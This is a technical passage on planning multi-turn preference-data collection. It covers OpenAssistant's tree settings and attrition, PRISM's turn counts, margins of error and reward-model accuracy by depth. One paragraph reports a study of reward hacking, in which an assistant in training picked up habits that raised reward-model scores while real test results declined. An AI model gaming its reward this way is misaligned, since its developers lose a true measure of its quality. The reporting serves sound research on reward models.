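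An early sketch of the project would have needed even more messages. The slides *OpenAssistant Data Collection MVP*, from LAION, the nonprofit that hosted the project, show a tree in which every first reply has two follow-ups. If every step had two replies and two follow-ups, three full turns would take 63 messages. The published setting of one follow-up per reply reduces that to 21, which is still over twice the target.

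### What a maximum depth of five allows

The project's documents count depth in different ways. LAION's slides number the levels from zero, with the opening message as L0, the first replies as L1, the follow-ups as L2 and the next replies as L3. By this count, a limit of 5 includes the turn 3 replies, which are at L5.

The paper seems to count differently. It includes a drawing of a 12-message tree and describes its depth as 4. The tree in LAION's slides also has 12 messages, on levels L0 to L3, so if the two drawings show the same tree, the paper's caption counts L0 as level 1. By that count, a limit of 5 would end the tree at L4, with only two turns of replies and a final level of follow-ups that nobody could answer.

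The setting is more likely based on the count from zero, since it would be odd to ask volunteers for a last round of follow-ups and then forbid replies to them. The target of nine messages is also exactly enough for three turns along a single path, but it is exactly enough for two full turns too, so the match could be a coincidence.

Both readings give the same result for a tree that fills level by level. Such a tree has 13 messages when full down to L4 and 21 when full down to L5, so it reaches the nine-message target first either way. The choice of reading matters only for narrower trees, which could reach turn 3 under one reading but not the other.

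A dataset's stated maximum depth is therefore weak evidence that the dataset contains comparisons at that depth. Anyone planning a similar collection should work out how many messages a full tree would need to reach the maximum depth, and compare that number with the limit on tree size. If the limit is smaller, they can raise it, continue fewer replies, or accept that many trees will stop early.

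### Forty-five tasks for three pairs

If no model helps, volunteers write all nine messages, which takes nine tasks. Three people review each message, which adds 27 tasks. The tree has three pairs of sibling replies, and three people rank each pair, which adds nine more. The total for either shape in the table is 45 tasks, or 15 for each distinct pair.

Only a fifth of those tasks are rankings, while three-fifths are reviews. Reviews probably took up less than three-fifths of the time, because checking a message for spam is much quicker than researching and writing an answer. About a fifth of the reviews were also short, since reviewers rarely had to fill in every label for a follow-up.

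The 15 tasks should not all be counted toward the comparison, because the conversations had two planned uses. According to LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers*, a model would first learn to imitate the human-written replies, and the rankings would then be used to train a reward model. A developer who wanted only comparisons would have less reason to pay people to write replies.

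A third reply to each user message would have greatly reduced the work per pair. One user message and its $b$ replies take $4(b+1)$ tasks to write and review, plus three rankings. That is 15 tasks for two replies, 19 for three and 23 for four. Three replies form three pairs, so the number of tasks per pair falls from 15 to about 6, and with four replies it falls to about 4. Those pairs overlap, so a full ranking of three replies is worth only about 2.3 separate comparisons, but the third reply still cuts the work per comparison from 15 tasks to about 8. The saving is so large because the user message has to be reviewed and three rankings organised however many replies there are.

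However, three replies and a user message use four of the nine messages, so the tree has room for only two complete sets of replies instead of three. A wider tree would be even shallower unless the size target increased.

Giving tasks to different people also adds reading that the task count doesn't include. Both trees take 45 tasks, so suppose a new person does each one. In the tree that fills level by level, six messages follow one earlier exchange. A writer and three reviewers must read that exchange for each message, which makes 24 readings. The six rankings at turn 2 bring the total to 30, or 15 minutes at the assumed 30 seconds per exchange. The single path needs 45 readings, or 22.5 minutes, because everyone who works on turn 3 must read two earlier exchanges. The extra reading therefore adds 5 minutes per pair in the level-by-level tree and 7.5 in the single path.

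### The project's reported totals

The project reports that its volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks and produced 10,968 complete trees. That is about 57 tasks per complete tree, compared with the 45 that the settings imply. Tasks spent on unfinished trees can account for the difference.

The complete trees were a little smaller than the target. They contained 92,365 messages, an average of 8.4 per tree, which fits a size limit that stopped most of them at about nine. With two replies per user message, the settings require five tasks per message. One person writes it, three review it, and ranking adds one more task on average, because every group of three messages needs three rankings. The complete trees should therefore have taken around 462,000 tasks, or 42 per tree.

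That leaves about 163,000 tasks, roughly a quarter of the total, for the 69,000 or so messages outside the complete trees. Of these messages, 52,159 are opening messages that never received a reply, many of them because they didn't win the lottery or failed review. The other 17,000 belong to about 3,400 trees that had started to grow but were not complete. This works out to about 2.4 tasks per message, enough to write it and have one or two people review it.

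This explanation is plausible, but it can't be exact because the settings changed during the project. Three separate reviews of every message in the dataset, plus the writing and the rankings of the complete trees, would have taken about 730,000 tasks. If the project had completed that many, it would probably have reported a higher figure than "over 625,000". Some messages must have had fewer separate reviews than the published settings required, or some trees fewer rankings.

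The number of waiting opening messages also suggests that the rules were once looser. Under the published settings, the system stopped requesting new opening messages in a language when more than 1,000 were waiting for the lottery. Of the 35 languages, 22 have fewer than 1,000 messages altogether, according to the page for LAION's *OpenAssistant Conversations Dataset (OASST1)*. If the limit had always applied, at most about 21,000 opening messages could have been waiting, well under half of the 52,159 that never grew. Either the limit was introduced later, or reviewers had rejected most of the others.

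Different trees may have grown under different settings at the same time. LAION's documentation page *Get Message Tree State* describes a request that returns the target size, maximum depth and maximum number of replies for a single tree, which would make little sense if every tree always had the same limits. The fields listed for the released dataset don't include these three settings, so its users can see a tree's shape but can't look up the limits it grew under.

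The number of quality ratings doesn't show how the tasks were divided. The dataset has 461,292 ratings, or 2.9 per message, close to the three reviews in the settings. If each rating was a separate task, ratings and the 152,867 human-written messages would account for 614,000 tasks, leaving only about 11,000 for ranking, or one per complete tree instead of the expected eight or nine. One likely reason is that volunteers could also rate a message while doing another task, so many ratings may not have been separate tasks. Another is that some complete trees may not have had all their rankings. The paper calls a tree complete once it has all its messages and moderation has finished, and the software could keep finished trees in a queue for ranking.

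Other differences are smaller. Models wrote 8,576 of the messages, which saved volunteers some writing, but work on deleted messages used up tasks without adding to the final trees. LAION's main file, which excludes spam and deleted messages, has 10,364 trees, and dividing the tasks by that number gives 60 per tree instead of 57.

A rough estimate of the work per comparison is still possible. If every user message in the complete trees had two replies, the 92,365 messages would contain about 30,800 distinct pairs, and the project would have used about 20 tasks per pair, not 15. Trees with three or more replies to a message would lower that figure, and unanswered follow-ups would raise it.

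A project that pays its contributors could avoid much of the extra work by requesting only as many opening messages as it meant to use. OpenAssistant had less reason to turn volunteers away from writing opening messages, their favourite task, because it paid no wages for the unused ones. Those messages still took reviewers' time. At three reviews each, every 15 unused opening messages would have taken 45 review tasks, the same as the number of rankings needed for 15 ranked pairs.

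## Measuring how conversations thin out with depth

OpenAssistant's settings limited the depth of its conversation trees, but most trees never came near the limit. A planner needs to know what share of conversations reach turn 4 to predict how many comparisons a collection will hold there. They also need to know why the other conversations stopped earlier if they want to change the number of comparisons.

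### Why conversations stop

A cap on size or depth is the easiest cause to spot, because many conversations end at exactly the same point. Other rules can also end a branch. UltraInteract, the dataset introduced in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), pairs a correct and an incorrect attempt at a reasoning problem at each turn. The correct attempt ends its branch, and only the incorrect one continues, for at most five turns. Late turns are fewer, and they also differ from early ones because they follow repeated failures. Every comparison at turn 4, for example, comes after three failed attempts.

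People also stop talking because they have their answer, lose interest or have met the minimum for payment. The number of conversations therefore usually falls gradually with depth, though a minimum length or a suggested maximum can cause a cluster of conversations to end at that length.

Some opening messages never get a reply, so their trees contribute no comparisons at any turn.

Deeper comparisons are more likely to be lost to deletion. A reply makes no sense without the messages before it, so, as Kilcher and colleagues explain, OpenAssistant had to delete everything below a deleted message, even when the later messages were fine. Suppose moderators approve the opening message and then delete each later message with a probability of 4%. A comparison at turn $t$ needs $2t$ of those messages to survive: the two siblings, plus one reply and one follow-up for every earlier turn. The probability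 that they all survive is $0.96^{2t}$, which is 92% at turn 1, 85% at turn 2, 78% at turn 3 and 66% at turn 5. The assumed 4% is realistic, since moderation had removed 3,422 messages from a sample of 74,781 in OpenAssistant, or 4.6%, although some of those were descendants of other deleted messages.

If a project exports its data while some conversations are still growing, their trees appear shorter than they would have become. Statisticians call such cases *censored*. Counting them as conversations that have ended overstates attrition.

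### Building the turn-by-turn table

The *survival rate* is the share of conversations at one turn that reach the next. If $N_t$ conversations reach turn $t$, the survival rate from that turn is $s_t = N_{t+1}/N_t$. In a single-path design, the number of usable comparisons at turn $t$ is

$$C_t = N_1 \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_{t-1} \times k_t \times q_t$$

Here $k_t$ is the number of pairs from each ranking at that turn, and $q_t$ is the share of those pairs that are usable. The number of comparisons can fall at later turns even when every conversation continues, because collectors may show fewer replies or discard more of the judgments.

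With branching, one conversation can become several, so $N_{t+1}/N_t$ can exceed 1. It is then safer to count the trees that reach each turn, which can only fall, and to count comparisons separately, because the two can change very differently with depth. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) examined discussion threads on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The average post got 5.57 direct replies, each direct reply got an average of 0.153 replies, and each reply one level further down got 0.008. At most 15% of the direct replies can have received an answer. Yet the average thread reached a depth of 1.38 levels, which implies that more than a third of threads had at least one second-level reply. This is possible because a thread with five or six direct replies has that many chances to go deeper.

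Anyone with a dataset's files can build the table if each message has a pointer to the message it answers. OpenAssistant's files call this pointer `parent_id`. They also record each message's role, its rank among its siblings, and whether it passed review or was later deleted. The steps are:

1. Remove messages that moderators deleted or reviewers rejected, along with everything below them.
2. Start from each opening message, which has no parent, and follow the links down, beginning a new turn at each follow-up.
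3. Group the assistant replies by parent, and keep the groups with at least two ranked replies.
4. For each turn, count the trees with a reply there, the user messages, the replies, and the pairs in the groups from step 3.

This example uses four small trees. The first is an unanswered opening message. The second has two replies to its opening message, a follow-up to one of them, and two replies to that follow-up. In the third, both replies to the opening message have a follow-up, but one follow-up has two replies and the other has one. The fourth had the same shape as the second until a moderator deleted the reply that the user had continued.

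| After cleaning | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User messages | 4 | 3 |
| Trees with at least one reply | 3 | 2 |
| Assistant replies | 5 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 2 | 2 |

Without the deletion, each turn would have had three comparisons. The deletion removed four messages and two comparisons, one at turn 2 and one at turn 1, where the remaining reply no longer had a sibling. Counting replies isn't enough, because each turn in the table has five replies but only four belong to a pair.

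A common mistake is to count from files already prepared for training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst*, a program for loading OpenAssistant's data, turns every path through a tree into a separate conversation and copies the shared early messages into each. The nine-message tree about candle wax would become four conversations with 16 messages in total, with the opening message appearing four times and replies A and B twice each. A count of those files would show four conversations at turn 1 instead of one, and the trees that branched most would influence the survival rate most.

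### Where OpenAssistant lost its trees

OpenAssistant's volunteers kept working after the first release. *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* covers messages collected up to 5 November 2023 and lists the state of all 70,642 trees on that date.

| State | Trees | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready for export | 13,854 | 19.6% |
| Single opening message, waiting for the lottery | 44,550 | 63.1% |
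| Opening message under review | 4,319 | 6.1% |
| Still growing | 3,102 | 4.4% |
| Halted by a moderator | 3,089 | 4.4% |
| Stopped because of low quality | 1,708 | 2.4% |
| In the ranking stage | 20 | under 0.1% |

Most of the loss happened before anyone had replied. The waiting and under-review trees make up 69% of the total, and their share doesn't show whether people lose interest at later turns. Of the 18,651 trees that had finished or stopped for good, 74% had finished. The completion rate among trees that started growing is probably higher, because some of the halted and low-quality trees may have failed at their opening message.

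The label "halted by a moderator" also covers trees that the software halted automatically. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, this happened when more than 25 volunteers had skipped the chance to reply to one of a tree's messages. An opening message that nobody wants to answer would therefore look like a moderation problem in the table. A planner who saw many trees halted this way should ask for easier or more interesting messages rather than stricter moderation.

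The trees that stopped partway held far fewer messages than the number of trees suggests. If every tree under review had only its opening message, the growing, halted, low-quality and ranking-stage trees together held 24,541 messages, or 12% of all messages in the release. That is about three per tree, compared with almost 10 in the complete trees, which held 135,174.

Trees waiting for the lottery don't necessarily wait forever either. The first release had 52,159 of them and 10,968 complete trees. By the second release, the number waiting had fallen by 7,609 and the number complete had risen by 2,886, so volunteers had probably turned some of the waiting messages into full conversations.

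The notes for this release say that the file of complete trees contains no spam or deleted messages, but the statistics for the same file list 4,376 deleted messages. In total, 5,657 of the file's messages, or 4.2%, had not been accepted, compared with 18.6% of messages outside the complete trees. Anyone counting comparisons should therefore apply the first of the four steps to this file too.

The release notes give the number of messages by language and trees by state, but OpenAssistant has not published the number of replies, or of nodes with two ranked siblings, at each depth. The published settings give only a rough range. If all 13,854 complete trees had nine messages and two replies to every user message, they would contain the following pairs.

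| | Grown level by level | Grown along one path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn 1 | 13,854 | 13,854 |
| Turn 2 | 27,708 | 13,854 |
| Turn 3 | 0 | 13,854 |

The real profile must differ from both columns. The complete trees average more than nine messages even without counting rejected messages, so some must have exceeded the target size. Those trees could have had more pairs at turn 3 or beyond.

The evidence is firmer on what happened immediately after turn 1. Kilcher and colleagues counted 91,829 user messages in the 66,497 trees of the first release. Each tree has one opening message, which leaves 25,332 follow-ups. At most 14,338 opening messages had passed the lottery, so there was an average of at least about 1.8 follow-ups for each opening message that could have received replies. OpenAssistant therefore had more places for comparisons after turn 1 than at turn 1, because users could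 continue several replies to the same message. It is unknown how many of those follow-ups received two ranked replies.

### Where PRISM's comparisons are

PRISM is more useful for studying when people choose to stop, because its participants held whole conversations and decided when to end them. It has 8,011 conversations by 1,396 people, with 68,371 rated replies across 27,172 turns, an average of 3.4 turns per conversation. Participants had to complete at least two turns and were asked to vary the length between two and ten. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* lists the same £9.90 budget for each participant, so longer conversations seem to have earned them nothing extra.

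Every conversation continued past turn 1. Turn 1 had up to four sibling replies, each from a different model, and later turns had two, both from the winning model. The share of comparisons at turn 1 therefore depends heavily on how one counts them. The table is based on the assumption that all four models replied to every opening message.

| What counts as a comparison | Turn 1 | All later turns | Share at turn 1 |
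| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each turn once | 8,011 | 19,161 | 29% |
| The winner against each other reply | 24,033 | 19,161 | 56% |
| The worth of a ranking in separate comparisons | about 30,700 | 19,161 | 62% |
| Every pair | 48,066 | 19,161 | 71% |

The third row uses the earlier estimate that a full ranking of four replies is worth about 3.8 separate comparisons. It is probably the fairest of the four rows, because counting every pair ignores the overlap between pairs, and counting each turn once ignores the extra replies.

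Some models failed or took longer than 30 seconds, and the researchers left out their replies. If every later turn had two replies, the opening turns had 30,049 in total, an average of 3.75 each. That lowers their share of all pairs from 71% to about 69%.

The later pairs are also harder to judge. Two replies from the same model resemble each other more than replies from different models do, and PRISM's participants gave them closer scores. Their average scores were also higher, which makes sense because participants had already picked the model. Because these scores are closer, a developer who drops pairs with nearly equal scores will lose a larger share of the later ones. In the formula for $C_t$, PRISM's $k_t$ falls from 6 to 1 after the first turn, and $q_t$ probably falls as well.

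### Does one survival rate fit?

Planning would be much easier if the same share $s$ of conversations continued after every turn. The average length would then be $1/(1-s)$ turns, and PRISM's average of 3.39 turns would imply a survival rate of 70.5%.

The researchers drew a histogram of conversation lengths but printed exact numbers only for participants. Its caption describes these as the people with conversations "at least as long" as each length. But the numbers add up to exactly 1,396, so each person must appear only once, at the length of their longest conversation. For example, 74 people never went beyond two turns, and another 264 had a longest conversation of three. Adding the counts from the longest length down to a given turn gives the number of people who ever reached that turn, and at least that many conversations must have reached it too.

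| Turn | People who ever reached it | Conversations if 70.5% always continue | Conversations if all, then 65%, then 53% continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,396 | 8,011 | 8,011 |
| 2 | 1,396 | 5,649 | 8,011 |
| 3 | 1,322 | 3,984 | 5,207 |
| 4 | 1,058 | 2,809 | 2,775 |
| 5 | 731 | 1,981 | 1,479 |
| 6 | 450 | 1,397 | 788 |
| 8 | 154 | 695 | 224 |
| 10 | 60 | 345 | 64 |
| 11 | 20 | 244 | 34 |

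The constant rate gives wrong predictions for both the shortest and the longest conversations. It predicts that 2,362 conversations would stop after one turn, which PRISM's rules didn't allow. It also predicts that 244 would reach turn 11, but only 20 people ever got that far. They would have needed an average of 12 such conversations each, and the researchers had asked each person for six conversations in total. A constant rate of 70.5% also overestimates the spread, giving a standard deviation of 2.8 turns, compared with 1.6 in the data.

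Starting the constant rate at turn 2 improves the fit, but not enough. The rate would then be 58%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 turns. It would also leave about 3,350 conversations at exactly two turns, but the histogram's axis is marked only up to 2,500, so the tallest bar is probably below 3,000.

The last column of the table shows a schedule that does fit. All conversations continue after turn 1, 65% continue after turn 2, and 53% of those remaining continue after each later turn. This matches the average length, the standard deviation and the approximate height of the tallest bar. Up to turn 13, it also has at least as many conversations reaching each turn as there were people who reached it, but it can't account for the one person whose conversation lasted 22 turns. Other schedules would fit too, so the column's figures are estimates. PRISM's files record the number of turns in every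 conversation, so a developer who has them can replace the estimates with exact counts.

By this estimate, turns 6 and beyond make up 6% of all turns but 2.5% of all pairs, or about 1,700 comparisons. Only 450 participants, about a third, reached turn 6, and 60 reached turn 10. The late comparisons therefore reflect the tastes of people who like long conversations or who followed the instruction to vary the length.

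The instructions seem to have affected the longest conversations too. The researchers had suggested a range of turns that ended at ten. 35 people had a longest conversation of nine turns, 40 people had one of ten turns, and 9 people had one of eleven turns.

People who have no minimum or target can behave differently. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), users of a planning tool could ask a language model to explain its plans. Half of their conversations ended after one question and one answer. The average was 4.3 messages, a little over two turns, with a standard deviation of 5.5 messages. A constant survival rate with the same average would give a standard deviation of only about 3.1. These lengths were more spread out than a constant rate predicts, unlike PRISM's, which were less spread out. Many people left after the first answer, and a few stayed for a long time. In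 such a collection, the survival rate would tend to rise with depth, because the people most likely to leave would already have gone.

Neither pattern is a safe default for a new project. A pilot needs the same minimum length, pay and instructions as the full collection, and enough conversations to measure survival rates at later turns. At PRISM's estimated rates, about 18 of 100 pilot conversations would reach turn 5 and about 5 would reach turn 7.

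Raising the minimum conversation length is one way to get more late turns. *PRISM-X*, which invited PRISM's participants back, required at least two minutes of conversation, or about five turns, instead of a fixed number of turns. This did not produce more sibling comparisons at depth, because participants talked to four models side by side and then judged the whole conversations. After the opening message, each model's replies had a different history.

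### A tree with nine levels

A collector can also avoid attrition by assigning later messages as separate jobs. *Topic-switch adapted Japanese Dialogue System based on PLATO-2* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of Japanese conversations that were all planned to have the same depth. The collection began with 50 topics, each with a fixed opening line, such as "Do you live with someone?" for the topic of family. Two groups of 30 people played the two speakers. The system gave each worker a conversation that needed another message, so nobody had to wait for a partner or stay for a whole conversation.

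Each conversation continued for eight messages after the opening line, for nine levels in all. Workers earned a flat 4 yen per message, or 32 yen (about $0.30) for a full conversation, whereas PRISM's participants apparently gained nothing by continuing. The researchers then removed low-quality and sensitive conversations.

The resulting tree grew wider with depth. The researchers extracted 1.68 million pairs of a message and its reply, and 1.26 million complete eight-message conversations. Each message after an opening line accounts for one pair, and each complete conversation has its own final message, so about three-quarters of the messages were on the last level. The complete conversations came from only 50 opening lines, an average of about 25,000 per opening.

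It is unclear how much of this the workers wrote. The paper's abstract also mentions news, television subtitles and Wikipedia as sources. If 60 people had written all 1.68 million messages in a little over three months, each would have had to write around 300 a day.

The collection shows that people working asynchronously can fill a tree to a planned depth, but it didn't produce preference data. Zeng and colleagues used the different replies to train a model to give varied answers, and their workers assessed the quality of conversations without ranking sibling replies. A collector would still have to pay people to rank the siblings at the last level, and someone new to the conversation would have to read eight earlier messages before judging any of them.

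## Checking whether the later turns hold enough comparisons

Whether a turn has enough comparisons depends on how a developer wants to use them. A few hundred may be enough to measure how well a reward model works at turn 6. Training the model to judge replies at turn 6 could take many more, or almost none if it can apply what it learned from earlier turns. Measurement is easier to plan for because a formula gives the number of comparisons needed.

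### The margin of error at one turn

To test a reward model, a developer runs it on comparisons that it didn't see in training and counts how often it gives the preferred reply the higher score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the uncertainty alongside such a result. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

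The margins are for a model that is right 65% of the time. If the developer repeated the test many times with new comparisons, the measured accuracy would fall within the margin of the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

| Test comparisons at the turn | Margin | Comparisons to collect there if 5% go to testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9 points | 2,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | 8,000 |
| 1,600 | 2 points | 32,000 |

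One hundred comparisons are enough to show that this model beats guessing, but not to distinguish 65% accuracy from 70%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many comparisons.

The last column uses the split from Bai and colleagues, who trained on 95% of their comparisons and tested on the other 5%. A developer can test on a larger share at late turns, but that leaves fewer comparisons for training. By the earlier estimate, PRISM has about 64 comparisons at turn 10, and testing on all of them would still leave a margin of error of about 12 points.

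Comparing two turns is harder, because both measurements contain error. With 1,600 test comparisons at turn 1 and 100 at turn 6, the margin of error on the difference is $\sqrt{2.3^2 + 9.3^2}$, or 9.6 points. Almost all of it comes from turn 6, so more testing at turn 1 would barely help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 60%, a developer needs nearly 1,500 test comparisons at each turn.

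The formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model gets 13 of 20 comparisons right, the formula gives a range of 44% to 86%, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 43% to 82%. With 65 of 100 right, the two ranges are nearly the same. The choice of formula therefore matters most at the turns with the fewest comparisons, where both ranges are too wide to be much use.

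### Pairs that count for less than one

Pairs from the same ranking aren't independent, so a reward model that looks wrong on one pair may look wrong on the rest. Statisticians call such a group of pairs a *cluster* and correct for the dependence with a number called the *design effect*.

Suppose each cluster holds $m$ pairs, and $r$ is the correlation between the results on any two of them. If $r$ is 0, knowing one result doesn't help to predict another. If it is 1, the reward model is either right on every pair in the cluster or wrong on every pair. Adding up the $m$ results gives a total whose variance has $m$ terms for the single results and $m(m-1)$ terms for the ways in which they vary together, each $r$ times as large. Independent results would have only the first $m$ terms. Dividing one variance by the other gives

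$$\text{design effect} = \frac{m + m(m-1)r}{m} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would have the same precision. A hundred rankings of four replies contain 600 pairs, six from each ranking. With $r$ at 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so the 600 pairs are equivalent to about 171 independent comparisons. The margin of error at 65% accuracy grows from 4 points to 7.

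By this calculation, a ranking of four counts as only 1.7 comparisons. The earlier figure of 3.8 measured the precision of the replies' scores and assumed that a person's successive choices were independent. For the six pairs to count as 3.8 comparisons here, $r$ would have to be about 0.1. A value of 0.5 is more cautious and allows for mistakes shared across pairs.

Miller's measurements suggest that both values are realistic, at least for tests of language models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the margin of error was 3.05 times as wide after correcting for clusters. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, so the questions were only as informative as roughly 1,030 independent ones. With an average of 16 questions per passage, $r$ is about 0.5. For a set of maths problems that each appeared in ten languages, $r$ was about 0.3, and for another reading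 test it was about 0.1.

Anyone with a reward model and some test comparisons can estimate the design effect. Suppose four rankings of three replies give three pairs each, and the model gets 3, 3, 2 and 0 of them right. That is 8 of 12, or an average of 2 per ranking. The differences from 2 are 1, 1, 0 and −2, and their squares sum to 6. If the pairs were independent, the expected sum would be $np(1-p)$, which is 12 × ⅔ × ⅓, or 2.67. Dividing 6 by 2.67 gives a design effect of 2.25, so the 12 pairs count as about five independent ones. A real estimate needs far more than four rankings, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that margins of error corrected this way are also unreliable in small samples.

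Pairs are nested within rankings, rankings within conversations, and conversations within people, so the right choice of cluster isn't always obvious. Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample or, in an experiment, assigned the treatment. A collector who recruited some people and wants to know how well the reward model would work for others should therefore treat each person as a cluster.

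Even a tiny correlation between comparisons from the same person can greatly reduce the effective count when each person contributes many. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. If the correlation $r$ is 0.01, then 1,000 comparisons from one person are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and no number of comparisons from that person can be equivalent to more than $1/r$, or 100. Twenty such people can supply the equivalent of at most 2,000 independent comparisons. If only five of them continue past turn 8, the limit there is 500.

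### The people, topics and histories that remain

A late turn can have a small margin of error and still give a misleading result, because the conversations that last differ from those that end early. Suppose a reward model is right 70% of the time about coding and 60% of the time about recipes, at every turn. A collection starts with 500 conversations on each topic, so the model's accuracy at turn 1 is 65%. By turn 6, 160 coding conversations and 40 recipe conversations remain, and its accuracy is 68%. The model seems to get better with depth, though it hasn't improved on either topic.

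The remedy is to follow the same conversations across turns. In this example, the 200 that reached turn 6 would also have scored 68% at turn 1. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests assistants on real patients' questions. All 238 of its conversations had at least three questions, so dropouts can't explain why GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, though harder follow-up questions might. Only 109 conversations reached the fourth question, 61 the fifth and 40 the sixth, so changes in the average from the fourth question on may come from the assistants or from conversations dropping out.

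PRISM's late comparisons came from a minority of its participants. People who hold long conversations can also have extra influence on training, because a ten-turn conversation can become ten training examples, one for each turn. Lambert notes that developers commonly split conversations this way, and warns that doing so carelessly can bias the data.

The kinds of request also change in later turns. For *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) read more than 200 conversations with an assistant and found two common patterns. Some users had a particular result in mind and kept asking for changes, while others explored a subject by asking about things that had come up in the conversation. Someone who gets a satisfactory answer to a quick factual question has little reason to do either, so such questions will be rare at turn 6.

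In a single-path design, the history before each late comparison consists entirely of replies that won, so the late comparisons contain little about how to recover from a poor answer. In ordinary use, an assistant writes only one reply per turn. If that reply is equally likely to be the better or the worse of two, only one conversation in 16 will reach turn 5 with the better reply at all four earlier turns.

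Bai and colleagues' data has this problem in two opposite forms. Workers seeking help continued from the more helpful reply, so their conversations tended to improve. Workers trying to provoke harmful replies continued from the more harmful one, so theirs got worse. The researchers believe this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they recommend always continuing from the better reply. That would give the two kinds of conversation similar histories, but it would also make bad histories even rarer.

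A mismatch in histories can grow once training begins. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an assistant in training continued its own conversations, so the reward model had to score replies in conversations that already contained the assistant's bad habits, such as opening one reply after another with "Okay". The reward model's scores kept rising while results on a separate test first improved and then declined. The same pattern appeared when the assistant wrote only one reply to a ready-made history, so unfamiliar histories can't be the whole cause.

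A count of comparisons by turn is therefore more useful alongside the numbers of different people and opening messages, the share of comparisons from the most active people, and the mix of topics at each turn.

### Accuracy by turn in Anthropic's data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known measurement of reward-model accuracy by turn. With two replies per turn, a typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Most of the paper's results use about 140,000 comparisons, of which 96,000 concerned helpfulness and 44,000 came from attempts to provoke harm. The reward models were somewhat more accurate at the first turn than at later turns, where their accuracy was nearly constant.

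This is surprising, because the later turns had fewer comparisons to learn from. If three-quarters of conversations continued after each turn, for an average of four turns, turn 8 would have about 13% as many comparisons as turn 1, a gap of almost three doublings. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled, so if a reward model had to learn each turn from that turn's comparisons alone, its accuracy would keep falling with depth. The most likely explanation for the flat line is that most of what makes a reply good at turn 2 also makes it good at turn 8, so the model can transfer what it learns. Having few comparisons at late turns would then do less harm than the counts suggest.

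Bai and colleagues chart accuracy beside the distribution of turns in the test set, which matters because a flat accuracy line is strong evidence only at turns with many comparisons. The charts have no table of counts, but the counts can be roughly estimated. For one of their analyses, the researchers held out 35% of the data, or about 49,000 comparisons. If the charts use that set and three-quarters of conversations continued after each turn, there would be about 1,600 test comparisons at turn 8 and 160 at turn 16. At 65% accuracy, the margins of error would be about 2 and 7 percentage points, before any correction for the small number of workers. If conversation lengths followed PRISM's pattern instead, the longest conversations would be even rarer.

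Noisy labels may also have flattened the line. The researchers agreed with their own workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 test comparisons. If 20% of labels are wrong, a true fall of 10 points in accuracy shows up as a fall of only 6. The researchers also dropped the weakest preferences. This could have flattened the line too if it removed more of the difficult pairs at late turns than at early ones, as it probably would in PRISM.

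However, some late comparisons should have been harder. Reward models in the same study became less accurate when both replies scored highly, and in the helpfulness conversations each turn built on the better of two replies. If accuracy held steady despite this, the case for transfer would be slightly stronger. But the result still covers only the depths, people and 2022 assistants in the data.

### Reward models and assistants in longer conversations

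More recent work tests reward models on much longer histories, with mixed results. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 118 counselling cases of six sessions each, some from published sources and some simulated. Reward models had to distinguish the counsellor's original reply from replies with subtle, deliberate faults. One format compared the original with a single flawed reply, and the harder format required models to rank it above four. Averaged over both formats, the best model's accuracy rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones. On the harder format, most of the six models tracked across sessions did worse in sessions 3 to 5. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, was right 62.3% of the time in session 1 and between 58.9% and 68.5% in sessions 4 to 6.

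Depth doesn't necessarily make judging harder, but the models read a running summary of the earlier sessions instead of the full conversations, which removed much of the difficulty of a long history.

Raw length caused a much sharper decline in Tang, Ji and colleagues' *LongRM* (2025). Four language models judged answers about a document or a long reasoning problem, with 150 tests at each range of lengths. Most did well when the material was under 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. At 4,000 tokens all four were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because they often failed to give their verdict in the required format. Chat histories can easily reach this length. Graf and colleagues' eight-turn test conversations run to as many as 4,700 tokens. But a question about a document depends on finding the right passage, whereas many late chat messages make sense with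 only the last exchange or two.

Many of the same researchers tested judges on long dialogues in *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen language models compared two records of what an assistant had remembered, in material of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Their average accuracy was about 50% for dialogue, 61% for reasoning over long texts and 68% for long pieces of writing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68% on dialogue. Newer models generally beat older ones, even much larger ones, so today's strongest models may well do better. The test covers memory rather than overall reply quality, so these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's.

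Assistants make mistakes in long conversations that they rarely make in short ones. *SEQUOR* (2026) measured how well they followed users' instructions over 50 turns. When users gave a single instruction at the start, average accuracy dropped by 26% between the first turn and the last. When users replaced their instructions partway through, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell again. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on how many turns have passed since the instruction than on the turn number.

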